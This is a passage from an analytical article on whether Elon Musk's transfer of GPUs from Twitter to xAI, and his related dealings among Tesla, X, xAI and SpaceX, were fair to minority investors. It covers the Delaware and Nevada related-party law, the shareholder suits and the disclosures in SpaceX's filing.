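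Payment in xAI shares would not have eased Twitter's shortage of cash, but in hindsight it would have been by far the best deal for its investors. At the Series A price, $100 million would have bought 100 million shares, which would have been worth $7.5 billion by the end of 2025, when investors were paying $75.46 a share. xAI could also have failed, as most young companies do. SpaceX did not disclose what X gave for its 250 million shares. It may have included the spring chips, data, staff or cash.

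If X had sold the GPUs for cash, the sale might have triggered a clause in its main loan that required early repayment from the proceeds of certain asset sales. No sale had triggered that clause by the end of 2025, but the clause had exceptions, so this is only slight evidence against a cash sale.

### Relief for Twitter or a loss of its opportunity

There is a good case that charging xAI would have been fair to Twitter's investors, even generous. If Musk ordered the chips for xAI's models, Twitter had only advanced the money, and the right price would be the cost plus interest. Two months' interest on $100 million at 12% is $2 million, and the minority investors' share of that is $500,000. Twitter also needed the cash, and if the order consisted of A100s, the chips would probably lose value quickly because a much faster successor was already on sale.

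But Nvidia could not meet demand that spring, so a place in its queue was itself valuable. A company that gave up chips at cost might have had to wait months for replacements or pay a reseller far more. If Twitter had ordered the chips for its own language model, xAI would have taken over the project along with the hardware, and the project was worth much more than any discount on the chips. Twitter also had the archive of posts and the data centers that such a project needed.

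Twitter probably could not have carried out the project alone. xAI raised $13 billion from investors in 2024, and few of them would have put that much into a social network burdened with the takeover debt. A separate company was probably the better way to raise the money. An independent Twitter board could have accepted that and still asked for a substantial stake in xAI in exchange for Twitter's chips and data. The stake Musk announced in November looks like such an exchange, but he decided its size himself.

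### The legal tests

A deal between two companies under one person's control is a related-party transaction. The law generally permits such deals, but courts are concerned that nobody may have negotiated for the weaker side. Delaware, where Twitter was incorporated until March 2023, has the most developed rules. When a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal and no independent body has approved it, he must usually prove that the deal was entirely fair. A court compares the price with an arm's-length price and examines the process, including who started the deal, who negotiated it and what the other owners knew.

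Independent approval can spare the controller that burden. Delaware's courts had required approval by both a committee of independent directors and a vote of minority shareholders, but under the state's Senate Bill 21, passed in 2025, either one is enough for most deals. The state's supreme court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026).

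The process behind the chip transfer would have been hard to defend. Musk had made himself Twitter's only director in October 2022, and there is no sign that he had appointed independent ones by May. But a court can uphold a deal made through a poor process if the price was fair, as with Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase in 2016 of SolarCity, a solar-panel company in which Musk was the largest shareholder. The trial judge found that Musk had been more involved than someone with his conflict should have been, but that Tesla had paid a fair price. Teslarati reported that Delaware's supreme court upheld the result in June 2023 despite errors in parts of the judge's analysis.

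A separate rule forbids directors from taking a business opportunity that belongs to their company. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a candy company had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with his employer's money, facilities and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over the Pepsi shares. Courts ask, among other things, whether the company could have afforded the opportunity and whether it fell within its line of business. Twitter's cash shortage would have helped Musk on the first point, but the company had just ordered 10,000 GPUs, which suggests that it could afford at least to start pursuing the opportunity.

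By May 2023, however, both companies were Nevada corporations, and Nevada law protects directors considerably more. A conflicted deal can stand if disinterested directors approve it, shareholders approve it in good faith, or it is fair to the company. The statute counts the conflicted director's own shares in the shareholders' vote, so Musk could have carried such a vote alone. To make a director pay damages, a plaintiff must also show intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. In *Guzman v. Johnson* (2021), the Nevada Supreme Court held that a director's personal interest in a deal does not by itself remove this protection. Underpricing some chips in good faith would therefore probably not have made Musk liable.

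The investors also had little reason to sue. An investor with 3% of Twitter would have lost $900,000 in the worked example, which was trivial compared with the chance to invest in xAI. Ellison, Alwaleed, Dorsey, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz all became xAI investors. No Twitter investor is known to have sued over the chips.

### The SpaceX loan and the Tesla chips

Musk had already used one company's resources to help another. In October 2022, the month he bought Twitter, SpaceX lent him $1 billion, secured by some of his SpaceX shares. He repaid it with interest in November. SpaceX's other investors seem to have lost nothing, but for some weeks they bore the risk of a loan to the man who controlled the company. The public learned of the loan only in September 2023, from the Wall Street Journal.

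The diversion of Tesla's GPUs resembles the Twitter case more closely. In June 2024 CNBC published Nvidia e-mails from the previous December about Musk's decision to send X the 12,000 H100s intended for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla was to receive a similar number that X had ordered for delivery in January and June 2024, so Tesla would still get its chips, but later. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so "they would have just sat in a warehouse." If that was true, the swap did Tesla little harm and may have been sensible. Tesla's shareholders could still object that Musk decided how much Tesla's place in the queue was worth while also running the company that received it.

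His financial incentive was stronger in that case. SpaceX put his stake in Tesla at about 20% in late 2025. With that stake and three quarters of X, he would have gained 55 cents from every dollar of value moved from Tesla to X, compared with 25 cents from every dollar moved from Twitter to an xAI that he wholly owned.

Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware. They accused Musk of redirecting Tesla's money and staff to companies such as xAI and X, and the board of doing nothing to stop him, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026). They also alleged insider trading. The lead plaintiffs were Rhode Island's public pension fund and the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*.

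On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the case without deciding whether the shareholders were right, because Tesla had adopted a bylaw sending such suits to Texas after it reincorporated there in 2024. She applied the bylaw even though the conduct at issue came before the move, according to Jarvis (2026), *Tesla Wins Chancery Suit Dismissal After Move To Texas*. In the latest reported step, the shareholders appealed to Delaware's supreme court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

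The choice of state could decide the outcome. Texas allows companies to restrict suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. In 2025, Tesla adopted a rule that only holders of at least 3% of its shares may bring such suits. At a market value of $1 trillion, 3% would be worth $30 billion. If Tesla can apply the rule to these claims, the pension funds would need to join with other large shareholders to reach 3% and continue.

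### What the mergers changed

On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X. Musk announced that the deal valued X's equity at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion, and X's investors received 2.776 xAI shares for each X share. X had raised close to $1 billion that month at a valuation of about $32 billion, which gives the $33 billion price some support, although Musk had reportedly taken part in that round.

xAI's valuation mattered just as much to X's investors, since they took their payment in its shares. At $33 billion against $80 billion, they received about 29% of the combined company. Had Musk used the $50 billion at which outsiders had invested three months earlier, they would have received about 40%. xAI may well have grown more valuable over the winter, but again no independent party is known to have bargained for them.

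From then on, X's former investors owned the chips and the AI models in the same proportion, so a transfer between the two businesses could no longer cost them anything. Any gain or loss from 2023 had become part of the exchange ratio, where its effect would have been tiny, since $30 million is less than 0.1% of $33 billion.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, after investing about $2 billion in it in 2025. The deal made Twitter's early backers part-owners of a profitable rocket and satellite business. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, before a later stock split, so an original X share became about 0.4 of a SpaceX share. SpaceX offered xAI's staff a cash alternative of $75.46 per xAI share, which valued an original X share at about $209.

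SpaceX's existing investors now had more reason to worry. xAI had heavy debts and little revenue, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presented the deal as a rescue. The AI business, including X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion SpaceX's satellite internet business earned. xAI's debt also put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line until its banks granted a waiver. Musk held 85.1% of the votes in the combined company as of May 2026.

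### What the companies disclosed

Twitter stopped publishing accounts when Musk took it private, and xAI had never been required to publish any. A company selling shares to the public must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which its directors, executives or large shareholders have a material interest. Private companies usually have to give such information only to investors and lenders whose contracts entitle them to it.

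SpaceX's filing ended much of this secrecy, but it does not show whether xAI paid for the 2023 chips. Because Musk had controlled SpaceX, X and xAI throughout, the accounts combine them as though they had always been one company, and payments between them cancel out. SpaceX provided no separate accounts for X or xAI. Its list of related-party dealings includes older X and xAI agreements only if they were still in effect after the 2026 merger, so a payment that xAI completed in 2023 would not appear there either.

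Dealings with outsiders do appear, including xAI's purchases of goods and services from Tesla, mostly large batteries, for $191 million in 2024 and $506 million in 2025. In the largest dealing, an xAI subsidiary sold GPUs to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by the SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, and leased them back. Three such leases commit it to payments of $20.2 billion. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reported that investors were increasingly scrutinizing the overlap among Musk's companies.

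Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the subsidiary had never given up control of the chips. SpaceX therefore had to record the arrangement as borrowing, with $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 and another $5.4 billion early in 2026. By the same reasoning, if xAI had "bought" GPUs in 2023 that stayed in Twitter's data center under Twitter's control, an auditor might have treated the payment as a loan to Twitter.

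The most specific figure in the filing that would include the original order is the $463 million that X and xAI together spent on equipment and other long-term assets in 2023. An order of $50 million to $100 million would have been between 11% and 22% of that total, whichever company paid.
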